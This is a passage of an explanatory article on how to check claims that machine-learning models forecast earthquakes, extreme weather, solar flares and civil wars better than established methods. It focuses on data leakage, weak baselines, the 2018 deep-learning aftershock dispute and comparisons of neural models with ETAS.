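# How to verify claimed forecasting gains of machine learning in rare-event sciences

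## What a claim of better forecasting says, and why rare events make it hard to check

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened afterwards to measure how good they were. Meteorologists have done this since the nineteenth century. It has become more important since the early 2020s, because researchers now report that machine-learning models, which are fitted to large amounts of past data, forecast earthquakes, extreme weather and political events better than established methods or human experts. Each such report compares two sets of forecasts for the same events. A few months of results can show which set is better when the events are frequent, but severe earthquakes, record heat and wars are rare, so there is little evidence to judge by.

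### Forecast, prediction and early warning

Seismologists distinguish between forecasts and predictions, though the words mean much the same in everyday English. A forecast gives a probability, or an expected number, for earthquakes in a stated place, time window and size range. A prediction is a statement that a particular earthquake will occur, with its place, time and magnitude. An early warning differs from both because it goes out after an earthquake has started, seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. The USGS mostly uses "forecast" for aftershocks and calls its long-term figures "probabilities", but both are forecasts by the definition above.

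The USGS states that "Neither the USGS nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake," and it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. Phelan (2026), in *Scientists Used AI to Find Hidden Earthquake Signals*, quoted that position as current in July 2026. The machine-learning work in Phelan's article found 92 episodes of slow, silent slip in old recordings from California's San Andreas Fault, but predicted no earthquake. A possible counterexample comes from China. Several decades ago, small earthquakes and odd animal behaviour led many people there to sleep outdoors, and they survived the earthquake that followed. The USGS classes this as a forecast, and points out that China's next large earthquake had no precursors.

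Predictions and forecasts need different checks. A single event can confirm or refute a prediction if the prediction is specific. A prediction of a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days is too vague to test this way, because it is very likely to come true at any time. A forecast gives a probability, which a single event can't confirm or refute. For example, the USGS estimates that, worldwide, an earthquake has about a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week. That figure may be right whether or not a larger earthquake follows in a given case. Only a large number of cases can show whether one follows about one time in twenty.

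### How seismologists forecast earthquakes

Two regularities do most of the work. The first is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their size:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

Here $N$ is the number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more in a region and period, $a$ measures how active the region is, and $b$ sets the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones. In most regions $b$ is close to 1, so the number falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude, though real counts vary around this ratio. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues counted 169 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, and 13 of magnitude 4.95 or more, in two stretches of a California forecasting test between 2013 and 2018 (supplement to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*).

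Omori's law, the second regularity, is that the rate of aftershocks falls in proportion to $(t+c)^{-p}$, where $t$ is the time since the main earthquake, $c$ is a short delay before the decline sets in, and $p$ is usually near 1. Ten days after the main earthquake, the rate is therefore roughly a tenth of what it was after one day.

The USGS combines the two laws in its own aftershock forecasts:

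$$R = 10^{\,a+b(M_{main}-M)}\,(T+c)^{-p}$$

$R$ is the rate of aftershocks of at least magnitude $M$ at time $T$ after a mainshock of magnitude $M_{main}$, and $a$ now stands for how readily the region produces aftershocks. Adding up the rate over a week gives the expected number of aftershocks, $n$. If the aftershocks arrive independently, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$, so an expected number of 0.1 means a chance of 9.5%. The USGS also averages over its uncertainty about $a$. The formula's weakness, as the USGS acknowledges, is that it attributes every aftershock to the mainshock. It can forecast poorly when a large aftershock triggers many of its own.

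The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, removes that restriction. Every earthquake, large or small, raises the rate of later ones. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *SB-ETAS*, give its simplest form, which ignores location:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} K e^{\alpha(m_i-M_0)}\,(p-1)\,c^{\,p-1}\,(t-t_i+c)^{-p}$$

- $\lambda(t)$ is the expected number of earthquakes per unit of time at time $t$, given all that have happened so far.
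- $\mu$ is the background rate, which covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- The sum runs over every earlier earthquake $i$, with its time $t_i$ and magnitude $m_i$.
- $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and $K$ is the average number of direct aftershocks from an earthquake of that size.
- $\alpha$ sets how fast that number grows with magnitude. At $\alpha = 2.3$, a magnitude 6 triggers ten times as many as a magnitude 5.
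- $c$ and $p$ are Omori's constants again. The terms $(p-1)\,c^{\,p-1}$ only scale the decay curve so that its total is 1.

The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model draws each earthquake's magnitude at random from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution, regardless of earlier earthquakes. To make a forecast, seismologists simulate the coming days thousands of times, including aftershocks of aftershocks, and count how often an earthquake of the size in question occurs. In ETAS, a burst of small earthquakes therefore raises the chance of a big one only by raising the rate of earthquakes of every size. A machine-learning model would add something new if it could tell from the pattern of a sequence that the next earthquake would be large, which ETAS rules out by design.

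Fuller versions spread the triggered earthquakes over a map, with a rate that falls off with distance. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use a version with nine adjustable numbers. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for official forecasting. Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2024), in *Aftershock forecasting*, judged simple statistical models from the 1980s to be still the best available for aftershocks, though they found early machine-learning work promising. In August 2026, ETAS was still the benchmark in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026), which tests neural networks that output a changing earthquake rate.

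### How weather services forecast, and where AI models come in

Weather forecasting rests on physics to a degree that earthquake forecasting does not. A computer model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each of them, a few minutes at a time, out to ten days or more. It needs a complete starting state, and observations leave gaps. Forecasters fill these with an analysis, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet reanalysis* (2020) describes as a blend of observations with a short-range forecast from the previous analysis. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body.)

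Small errors in the starting state grow, and a single run doesn't show how reliable its forecast is. Weather services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs predict a flood in a town, a first estimate of the probability of a flood is 20%. ECMWF long produced a higher-resolution run called HRES alongside its ensemble, and many papers on AI weather models use HRES as the baseline. ECMWF later made HRES identical to the ensemble's control run, which starts from the undisturbed state, and stopped producing HRES as a separate run with the upgrade of 12 May 2026.

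A reanalysis applies the same blending to past weather, using one modern model and method for the whole period so that changes in forecasting practice do not look like changes in the weather. The most widely used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5. *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2023) describes data on a grid of roughly 31 km, at 137 levels of the atmosphere, for every hour from January 1940 until about five days ago. That is about 760,000 global snapshots.

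AI weather models use these snapshots as training examples. In the usual design, a neural network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. A training program compares the prediction with ERA5 for that hour, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over decades of weather. A ten-day forecast takes forty of these six-hour steps, each after the first starting from the previous prediction. ERA5 is released too late to start a live forecast, so live forecasts start from the day's operational analysis. For this reason, ECMWF fine-tuned its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on operational data after training it on ERA5.

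AIFS entered service in February 2025 and did very well at first. It later began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, according to a training presentation (ECMWF, 2026). One cause was an upgrade to the physics-based model that changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions. A good result on past data holds only while the inputs stay similar.

### Training sets and test sets

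Anyone who fits a model to past data has to hold some of the data back, because a flexible model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still be useless on new data. A neural network with millions of parameters can memorise a catalogue of thousands of earthquakes far more easily than ETAS, which has nine. Developers therefore fit the parameters on a training set, choose between versions of the model on a validation set, and keep a test set for the final measurement.

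For forecasting, the split should also be chronological, with the training years before the test years, because a real forecaster can learn only from the past. *EarthquakeNPP* splits its Californian catalogues, which run from 1971 to 2021, in this way. The test is still retrospective, because the events had already happened when the developers built the model. A prospective test uses events that happen after the model is fixed.

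### What "model A beats model B" has to specify

When ECMWF announced the May 2026 upgrade, it reported that the new AIFS forecasts ocean waves substantially better in the medium range than the physics-based model does. The claim gives a target (waves), a rough lead time (the medium range, up to about two weeks) and a baseline (the current physics-based model). Checking it also requires knowing the place, the score and the period of the test. Changing any of these six can change the result, as the earthquake tests show.

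Two forecasts are comparable only if they have the same target. The models in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* can use small earthquakes as input, but the score counts only those of magnitude 3.0 or more. An ETAS model fitted to data that include the smaller ones gives a rate for small and large earthquakes together, so the researchers convert it to a rate for magnitude 3.0 or more before comparing. Otherwise they would be comparing a rate of mostly tiny earthquakes with a rate of larger ones. The forecasts also need to cover the same area. One of the models in the Californian test covers only part of the state, and Bayona and colleagues warn against comparing its expected number of earthquakes with the count for the whole region.

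Lead time matters because a model that issues a new forecast every day has the previous day's earthquakes in its input, unlike a five-year forecast. The choice of baseline can matter more than anything else. The Californian test compares daily models with a baseline whose rates never change. On the day after a large earthquake, a model can beat that baseline by allowing for aftershocks, which seismologists have known how to do for decades. To beat ETAS, which already allows for aftershocks, a model must contribute something new. The choice of score, the formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a single number, can also reverse a ranking, because some scores penalise a confident miss far more heavily than others. The test period matters too. The two periods of the Californian test contained seven and six earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and Bayona and colleagues found that the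 models' measured advantage varied widely at the start of each.

### Sparse outcomes, late outcomes and repeated tuning

Weather provides many chances to check a forecast, because each day brings a new global state to compare with the previous day's forecast at every grid point. Neighbouring hours and places resemble each other, so there are fewer independent cases than comparisons, but a year of forecasts is usually enough to tell a better model from a worse one for ordinary weather. For extremes, there can be too few cases to tell. A heatwave that strikes a given place once a century has occurred there about once in the period ERA5 covers.

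Large earthquakes provide few chances to check a forecast at a single site. The USGS geologist Kate Scharer and a team dug trenches across the San Andreas Fault at Frazier Mountain, north of Los Angeles, and found evidence of ten ruptures between 800 CE and 1857, most of them probably of magnitude 7.0 to 7.5, according to USGS's *Prehistoric earthquakes discovered along San Andreas Fault*. The ruptures were about a century apart on average, but the gaps ranged from about 22 to 186 years, according to the team's *Ground rupturing earthquakes northern Big Bend San Andreas Fault California 800 AD*. The fault has not ruptured there since 1857, so no modern instrument has recorded a rupture at that site.

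A larger region helps only somewhat. USGS's *New long term earthquake forecast California* gives a statewide rate of one earthquake of around magnitude 6.7 per 6.3 years, compared with one per 4.8 years in the previous assessment, so even the official estimates of the base rate differ by about 30%. At the newer rate, a ten-year test would include 1.6 such earthquakes on average and have about a one in five chance of including none.

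Outcomes can also come late. The 2014 forecast for California covers the following 30 years. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the UCERF3*, Field and colleagues report an average probability of 53% for an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more on the southern San Andreas, with individual versions of the model ranging from 17% to 93%. We may not know the outcome until 2044, and it will be weak evidence about which version was right. If the earthquake happens, it will have been only about five and a half times as likely under the highest figure as under the lowest. Forecasts of political events can have the same problem when the question takes years to resolve.

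The third difficulty is repeated tuning on the same few events. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a model on one small test set, and none is better than the baseline. If each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, and the versions err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers this chance, but many research groups working on the same public catalogue raise it again, and unsuccessful versions are seldom published. Carefully separating training and test data does not solve the problem, because seismologists know the famous earthquake sequences of the past decades well, and that knowledge can shape a model's design before anyone divides the data.

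## Leakage of test data into training, and the dispute over deep learning for aftershocks

A test set measures skill only if the model has learned nothing from it. Leakage breaks this condition by giving the model information, in training or in testing, that a real forecaster would not have had. It usually makes the score too high, and the error shows up only when the model is tested on new events. When those events are rare, an inflated score can go undetected for years.

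### The forms that leakage takes

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted such errors into eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The forecasting examples in the table are illustrations, not cases from their survey.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Developers score the model on its own training data | A network reproduces the earthquake catalogue it learned from |
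| Preprocessing on all the data | Developers scale, fill in or resample the data before splitting them | The "normal" temperature includes the test years |
| Feature selection on all the data | Developers choose inputs by their success on the test set too | A team tries 200 warning signs and keeps the ten that fit the whole record best |
| Duplicates | The same case sits in both sets | Two agencies list one earthquake with slightly different magnitudes |
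| Illegitimate inputs | An input stands in for the outcome | Refugee numbers "predict" a war that has already begun |
| Temporal leakage | Training data come from after the test period | A model learns from 2015 and forecasts 2010 |
| Dependent samples | Training and test cases come from the same source | Two successive hours of one storm fall on opposite sides of the split |
| Sampling bias | The test cases differ from those the claim is about | A test leaves out the ambiguous cases |

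Seemingly harmless preprocessing can leak test data into training. Rare events make up a tiny share of most datasets, so developers often copy the rare cases until both classes are about the same size. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same event end up in both the training and test sets. The safe order is to split first, then calculate every scaling factor and choose every input using only the training set.

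An input can also reveal the outcome without anyone noticing. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Earthquake labels can cause a subtler leak. Seismologists call the largest earthquake of a sequence the mainshock and the smaller ones before it foreshocks, and they can assign these labels only once the sequence is over. Giving a model the label "foreshock" as an input therefore reveals that a larger earthquake will follow. Language models have a similar problem on a much larger scale, since their training text may report the outcome of the event they are asked to forecast.

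Dependence between samples is the hardest type of leakage to rule out, because researchers may not know how their cases are related. Whether it counts as leakage also depends on the claim. Suppose a model updates its forecast every day during an aftershock sequence. A forecaster would know about the earlier aftershocks, so it is fair to train on the first week and test on the second. The same split would be misleading if the developers claimed that the model works on sequences it has never seen.

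Even a chronological split can leak test data into training at the boundary. If each sample is labeled by whether a large earthquake follows within 30 days, the labels for the last 30 days of training samples depend partly on events in the test period. Developers need to leave a gap of at least 30 days between the training and test sets.

### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset has 50 earthquake sequences with 100 samples each, and the samples within a sequence are nearly identical. The task is to predict whether a sample's sequence ended in a large earthquake. Half of the sequences did, but nothing in the data indicates which, so no model can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on sequences it has not seen.

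A random 80/20 split puts 4,000 samples in the training set and 1,000 in the test set, with an average of 80 training samples and 20 test samples from each sequence. A sequence would be new to the model only if all 100 of its samples fell in the test set, and the chance of that happening to any of the 50 sequences is less than 1 in $10^{68}$. So every sequence in the test set also appears in the training set. A program that finds the most similar training sample and repeats its outcome will score close to 100%, although it has learned nothing about earthquakes.

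If the developers split by sequence instead, 40 sequences go into training and ten into the test. The test set still has 1,000 samples, but the look-up program now gets about half of them right, as it should. But the test has only ten independent cases, and someone who tosses a coin for each sequence will get eight or more right about 5% of the time. Anyone who mistook the 1,000 samples for independent cases would think a score of 80% was far too high to be luck.

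Such errors do get into print, and a published benchmark of Japanese earthquakes for neural networks also had a flawed split.

### Solar flares

Solar-flare forecasting is structured much like the worked example. Flares are sudden releases of magnetic energy on the Sun, mostly from active regions, which are patches of strong magnetic field that take up to two weeks to cross its visible face. A typical model uses a magnetic image of one region to forecast whether that region will produce a flare within 24 hours.

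Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction*, describe a public dataset with 950,047 such images from only 1,570 active regions, about 600 per region. Two images taken half an hour apart look almost the same, and their 24-hour windows overlap by 23 and a half hours, so they nearly always have the same outcome. Shao and colleagues warn that splitting such data randomly can cause severe leakage. The dataset therefore comes with fixed training, validation and test sets, with each region in only one of them.

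Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, measured how much the overlap matters for one neural network. They built two test sets of about 3,100 images each, one with only regions absent from the training data and the other with regions that had other images in it. They scored the network by the true skill statistic, which is the share of flaring cases it catches minus the share of quiet cases it wrongly flags. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.734 on new regions and 0.762 on familiar ones. The whole difference came from catching more flares on familiar regions (90.7% against 87.3%), since false alarms were slightly more frequent there.

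The gap is small. Even if every image were an independent case, it would be only about 1.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, and the images are far from independent. Zheng and colleagues did not set out to study leakage systematically, and their result is weak evidence about its size. Flares of this strength may be fairly predictable from the magnetic field, so that memorising regions adds little to what a network can learn without leakage. In the worked example, by contrast, there was nothing to learn, and all of the apparent skill came from leakage. Still, the headline score of 0.748 combines the two test sets, so about half of the test data behind it is affected by leakage.

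Other recent work on flares avoids the overlap. *PRESOL* (2025), which describes a web-based forecasting tool, keeps all the samples of a region in one set. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) does the same, and splits the data before any resampling. Neither split is chronological, so a model can still be trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2012. A split by year would be closer to real forecasting, but the 2026 paper notes that solar activity rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, so some test periods contain no major flares to test on.

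### How common leakage is, and what it did to forecasts of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning papers in their own field for errors. The reviews covered 17 scientific fields, and all of them reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together identified 648 papers with leakage.

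These totals are probably too low for the fields they cover, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. But they do not give a rate for science as a whole, since Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. The rates also vary widely. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Neither seismology nor weather forecasting is on the list, which may only mean that nobody had reviewed those fields for such errors. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, surveyed 77 papers and concluded that leakage was difficult to judge without reproducing each study.

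Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced studies in one field, civil war prediction. Political scientists had begun to replace logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, with more complex machine-learning models. Some reported nearly perfect results. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and had published their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed a clear advantage for complex models.

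In three of the four studies, the error came from how researchers had filled gaps in the data. Records of poor or unstable countries have many missing values, which researchers often estimate from the values they do have. One team filled in the training and test data together. If that calculation includes the test outcomes, the filled-in inputs contain information about them. Two other teams reused a dataset that someone had already filled in, which made it unsuitable for their test. The fourth team used inputs that were proxies for war itself.

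Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and compared the models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In three of the papers the advantage of the complex models disappeared, and in the fourth it fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of logistic regression too, but the complex models gained more from it because they were more flexible. Leakage can therefore still bias a comparison between a new model and an old one when both use the same data.

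Separately, nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or error range for their comparisons. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent performance.

They propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers explain why each type of leakage is absent. Answering the questions would have exposed the errors in all four papers. But nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and readers could not have found any of the errors from the four papers alone.

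### The aftershock network of 2018

The best-known dispute about leakage in earthquake science concerns where aftershocks occur. The rate of aftershocks follows Omori's law, but their locations are harder to forecast. For decades, many seismologists have explained them by the way an earthquake redistributes stress in the surrounding rock. The usual measure is the change in Coulomb failure stress:

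$$\Delta CFS = \Delta\tau + \mu\,\Delta\sigma_n$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, $\Delta\sigma_n$ is the change in the stress that pulls them apart, and $\mu$ is a coefficient of friction. A positive value means the fault is closer to slipping. Areas with negative values are called "stress shadows", and the theory predicts few aftershocks there because slip is less likely.

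In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, published in *Nature* in 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues from Harvard University and Google reported that a neural network did far better. They used 199 published models of how faults had slipped in 118 large earthquakes. They divided the rock around each fault into cubes 5 km wide, out to 100 km horizontally and down to 50 km, and calculated the change in stress at the centre of each cube. The network predicted whether a cube would contain at least one aftershock within a year. Its inputs were the absolute values of the six components of the stress change, and their negatives. It had six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

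The training set contained more than 131,000 "mainshock–aftershock pairs" and the test set more than 30,000. Each pair is one aftershock and its mainshock, so these figures count aftershocks. Because aftershocks cluster heavily, the number of independent cases is closer to the number of mainshocks, which was about 30 in the test set.

DeVries and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of aftershock cubes a model correctly flags against the share of empty cubes it wrongly flags. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different threshold for counting a cube as "aftershocks expected". The AUC was 0.849 for the network and 0.583 for Coulomb stress. This means that, given one cube with aftershocks and one without, the network ranked them correctly about 85% of the time and Coulomb stress about 58% of the time, which is little better than chance.

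A high AUC does not mean that most warnings are right. About 2% of the cubes in the training data contained aftershocks. At the team's chosen threshold, 6% of the cubes the network flagged in the test contained aftershocks, compared with 3% for Coulomb stress. *Nature*'s news headline, "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks", overstated this result.

### Shah's leakage charge

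Rajiv Shah, then a data scientist at DataRobot, tried to reproduce the result and concluded that it was unsound. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah (2019) argued that test data had leaked into training and that nobody should build a six-layer network when a simpler model is equally accurate. Shah wrote to DeVries, got no answer to these concerns, and then spent six months preparing a critique for *Nature*.

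*Nature* replied in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction because DeVries and colleagues mainly wanted insight into nature and were concerned "not with details of the algorithm design". DeVries and the senior author, Brendan Meade, told the journal that Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, they wrote that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to gain insight into aftershock patterns and had done so.

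This was a poor answer to a charge of leakage. The insight came from studying what the network had learned, and the network was worth studying because it had done well on the test set. If that score had been an artefact of leakage, the insight would have lost its support. *Nature* could have defended the paper better by pointing out that the evidence for harmful leakage is weak.

The evidence in Shah's post is that the network had a much higher AUC on the test set than on the training set. This is unusual and worth investigating, but leakage is not the obvious explanation, because a model that has memorised test cases should do about as well on them as on its training data. A simpler possibility is that the test set happened to contain easier earthquakes. The AUC varied widely between earthquakes. It was 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake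 in Japan. With that much variation, a test set of about 30 mainshocks could quite possibly be easier by chance.

DeVries and colleagues had also guarded against the most obvious leak by randomly assigning whole mainshocks to training or testing, which kept different slip models of one earthquake in the same set. As a further check, they drew ten new pairs of training and test sets with only one slip model per mainshock, and trained 20 networks on two versions of these sets. The results were similar overall, and the lowest AUC was 0.78.

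Two weaknesses remain in the split. It was not chronological, so the network learned from some earthquakes that happened after those in the test set. This probably matters little, since the physics of rock does not change from decade to decade. Separate mainshocks can also share aftershocks. The Izmit and Düzce earthquakes, both in the data, struck neighbouring parts of the same Turkish fault in August and November 1999. The team counted every earthquake near a rupture in the following year as an aftershock, so some earthquakes could count for both. If one mainshock was in the training set and the other in the test set, the two sets overlapped.

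The paper's own figures suggest that such overlap did not produce the result. DeVries and colleagues also scored two simple stress measures on the same test set: the largest change in shear stress on a plane of any orientation, and the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to judge how strongly a material is being distorted. AUC depends only on how a measure ranks the cubes, so neither measure needs training, and overlap could not have raised either score. Both had an AUC of 0.847. Overlap may have helped the network, but a score of about 0.85 on this test set is possible without it.

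One kind of leakage could have raised all of these scores. Seismologists compute slip models after the earthquake, sometimes years later, and often use the locations of early aftershocks to work out where the fault lies and how it tilts. The input may therefore contain information about the aftershocks being predicted. This would help simple measures as much as the network, so it would not explain the network's lead over Coulomb stress, but it could make 0.85 too optimistic for a forecast issued on the day of the earthquake.

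### One neuron against 13,451 parameters

Shah's second criticism has held up much better. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo, who worked on earthquake risk in Zurich, made the same point in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019). They first reproduced the network's AUC of 0.85, then replaced the network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single neuron. The regression had two adjustable parameters and one input, a simple measure of stress such as the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, and it also reached an AUC of 0.85.

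They went on to drop stress altogether. Their second model uses only the distance $r$ from the cube to the rupture and the average slip $d$ on the fault, both in metres:

$$\Pr = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18\,-\,2.32\log_{10} r\,+\,1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

This model has an AUC of 0.86 and three fitted coefficients, so a reader can work through it by hand. For an average slip of 1 metre, the formula gives 0.5 at about 24 km from the fault and higher values closer in. Because the coefficient for slip is half the size of the one for distance, four times as much slip doubles that distance to about 49 km. The model therefore predicts aftershocks near the fault, and further out when the fault slips more. Its outputs overstate the probability of aftershocks because Mignan and Broccardo fitted it to a sample with equal numbers of aftershock cubes and empty ones. Among the real test cubes with outputs above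 0.5, only about 5% contained aftershocks.

| Method | Fitted parameters | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 | DeVries and colleagues |
| Largest change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 | DeVries and colleagues |
| Von Mises criterion | 0 | 0.847 | DeVries and colleagues |
| Deep neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 | DeVries and colleagues |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 | Mignan and Broccardo |
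| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | Mignan and Broccardo |

In October 2019, *Nature* published Mignan and Broccardo's criticism, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, together with Meade's *Reply to: One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Synced quotes Meade as replying that the close match between the network and a simpler model was "a core result of our paper".

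As Meade said, the 2018 paper reports that three simple stress measures each explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealised earthquake. The two-parameter regression adds less than it seems to, because a logistic curve with one input leaves the ranking of the cubes unchanged. The regression's AUC must therefore equal that of the stress measure, and DeVries and colleagues had already published AUCs for two such measures.

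Even with the reply, the abstract's main comparison is misleading. It compares the network's AUC of 0.849 with 0.583 for Coulomb stress but omits the 0.847 for the simple measures, so deep learning appears to have produced the gain. Mignan and Broccardo also point out that Meade, DeVries and others had published AUCs of about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017, a year before the network. The team's own earlier work was the fair baseline, and the network barely improved on it.

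Mignan also told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", meaning that it had fitted chance patterns in the training data. The published scores do not support this. An overfitted network should do clearly worse on test data than a simple model, but this one did about equally well. It had learned a simple pattern, despite having far more parameters than it needed. When DeVries and colleagues left out the deepest cubes, the network scored 0.833 and the simple measures scored 0.838, but the network scored higher than those measures in 18 of the team's 20 reruns.

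Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, convincingly explains why the extra layers did not help. Deep networks do well on images because they can combine many neighbouring pixels into shapes. DeVries and colleagues gave their network 12 numbers describing one cube at a time, not a map, so the input contained no shapes to find. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about what a network with richer inputs could do, and even less about the much more capable models of 2026.

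Weak baselines were common in the field at the time. Mignan and Broccardo surveyed 77 papers on neural networks and earthquakes and found that virtually all reported success, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Most of those baselines were other machine-learning methods, which researchers may have tuned less carefully than their own network. The problem persists, though some researchers now check for it themselves. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) cites the aftershock dispute as a warning and reports a similar result. Its network, which forecasts weekly earthquake counts on a map grid, at first beat a linear model, but the advantage disappeared once the linear model could use a separate average level for each grid cell.

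### What remains of the physical finding

DeVries and colleagues concluded that Coulomb stress, as they calculated it, is a poor guide to where aftershocks occur. Their network's map for an idealised earthquake shows a raised risk within about 10 km of the fault in all directions, including places where Coulomb theory predicts a stress shadow. They also concluded that the largest change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion and the sum of absolute stress components may be among the quantities that control how earthquakes trigger one another.

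The poor score for Coulomb stress counts against one common way of using it, but does not settle whether the theory behind it is correct. Nobody in the dispute challenged the AUC of 0.583, and the team had given Coulomb stress an advantage by using whichever of four sign conventions worked best for each slip model. But they calculated the stress only for faults parallel to the average orientation of the mainshock fault, and real aftershocks occur on faults that point in many directions. Mignan argues that the stress shadows beside the fault would vanish if the calculation assumed that the mainshock had released all of the regional stress. Coulomb stress might then also reach an AUC of about 0.85, though Mignan calls this speculation. Mignan and Broccardo also cite earlier work in which Coulomb stress improved forecasts, but only when combined with a statistical model and high-quality data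 on the rupture.

The positive conclusion, that these stress measures control aftershocks, is much weaker. All three measures are positive everywhere and shrink with distance from the fault, so they may simply be complicated ways of measuring how close a cube is to it. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks thin out with distance. Since distance and slip alone predict aftershocks slightly better than stress does, the test cannot show that these measures control them. Separating the effect of stress from that of distance would require comparing places at the same distance from a fault but with different stress changes, to see whether aftershocks vary with stress.

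## Neural networks against the standard earthquake model

The 2018 aftershock network's apparent advantage disappeared when Mignan and Broccardo compared it with a two-parameter model. Newer neural networks forecast how the rate of earthquakes changes over time, as ETAS does, so ETAS is their natural baseline. Several teams have reported that their networks match or beat it. The broadest common test so far is the EarthquakeNPP benchmark, which Stockman and colleagues published in its final form in 2026. None of the five neural models it tested beat ETAS.

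### How a baseline creates a gain

A gain is the difference between the new model's score and the baseline's, so a worse baseline score increases the gain as much as an equal improvement in the model's score. The easiest way to get a poor score is to choose a weak baseline, such as a constant-rate Poisson process, which treats earthquakes as independent.

ETAS is a much stronger baseline, but only if researchers fit it well. Zlydenko, Elidan and colleagues point out in *A neural encoder for earthquake rate forecasting* (2023) that quite different parameter values can fit a catalogue about equally well, which makes the best ones hard to find. Kelian Dascher-Cousineau, who developed a neural rival to ETAS, called ETAS "kind of brittle" in UC Santa Cruz's *Seismologists use deep learning to forecast earthquakes*. One of the main challenges in developing the rival model was getting ETAS to run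 properly on very large catalogues.

Even a well-fitted baseline is at a disadvantage if the new model has more information. If the new model then forecasts better, we can't tell from the comparison whether the network or the extra data produced the gain.

"Better than ETAS" is also ambiguous, because ETAS has many versions. Some use one constant background rate for a whole region, while others let the rate vary from place to place, as in *Forecasting the Largest Expected Earthquake in Canadian Seismogenic Zones*. An ETAS forecast can also include or leave out the aftershocks of future aftershocks, and this choice affects one of the comparisons below.

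### From an earthquake history to a rate

Like ETAS, a neural point process calculates the current earthquake rate from past earthquakes. RECAST (Recurrent Earthquake foreCAST), introduced in *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (Dascher-Cousineau, Shchur and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example because it ignores location. *Forecasting Landscapes and Earthquakes* (Dascher-Cousineau, 2022) describes how it works.

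1. The network reads the catalogue one earthquake at a time. It combines the time and magnitude of each earthquake with its "hidden state", a list of numbers that summarises everything it has read so far, to produce a new hidden state.
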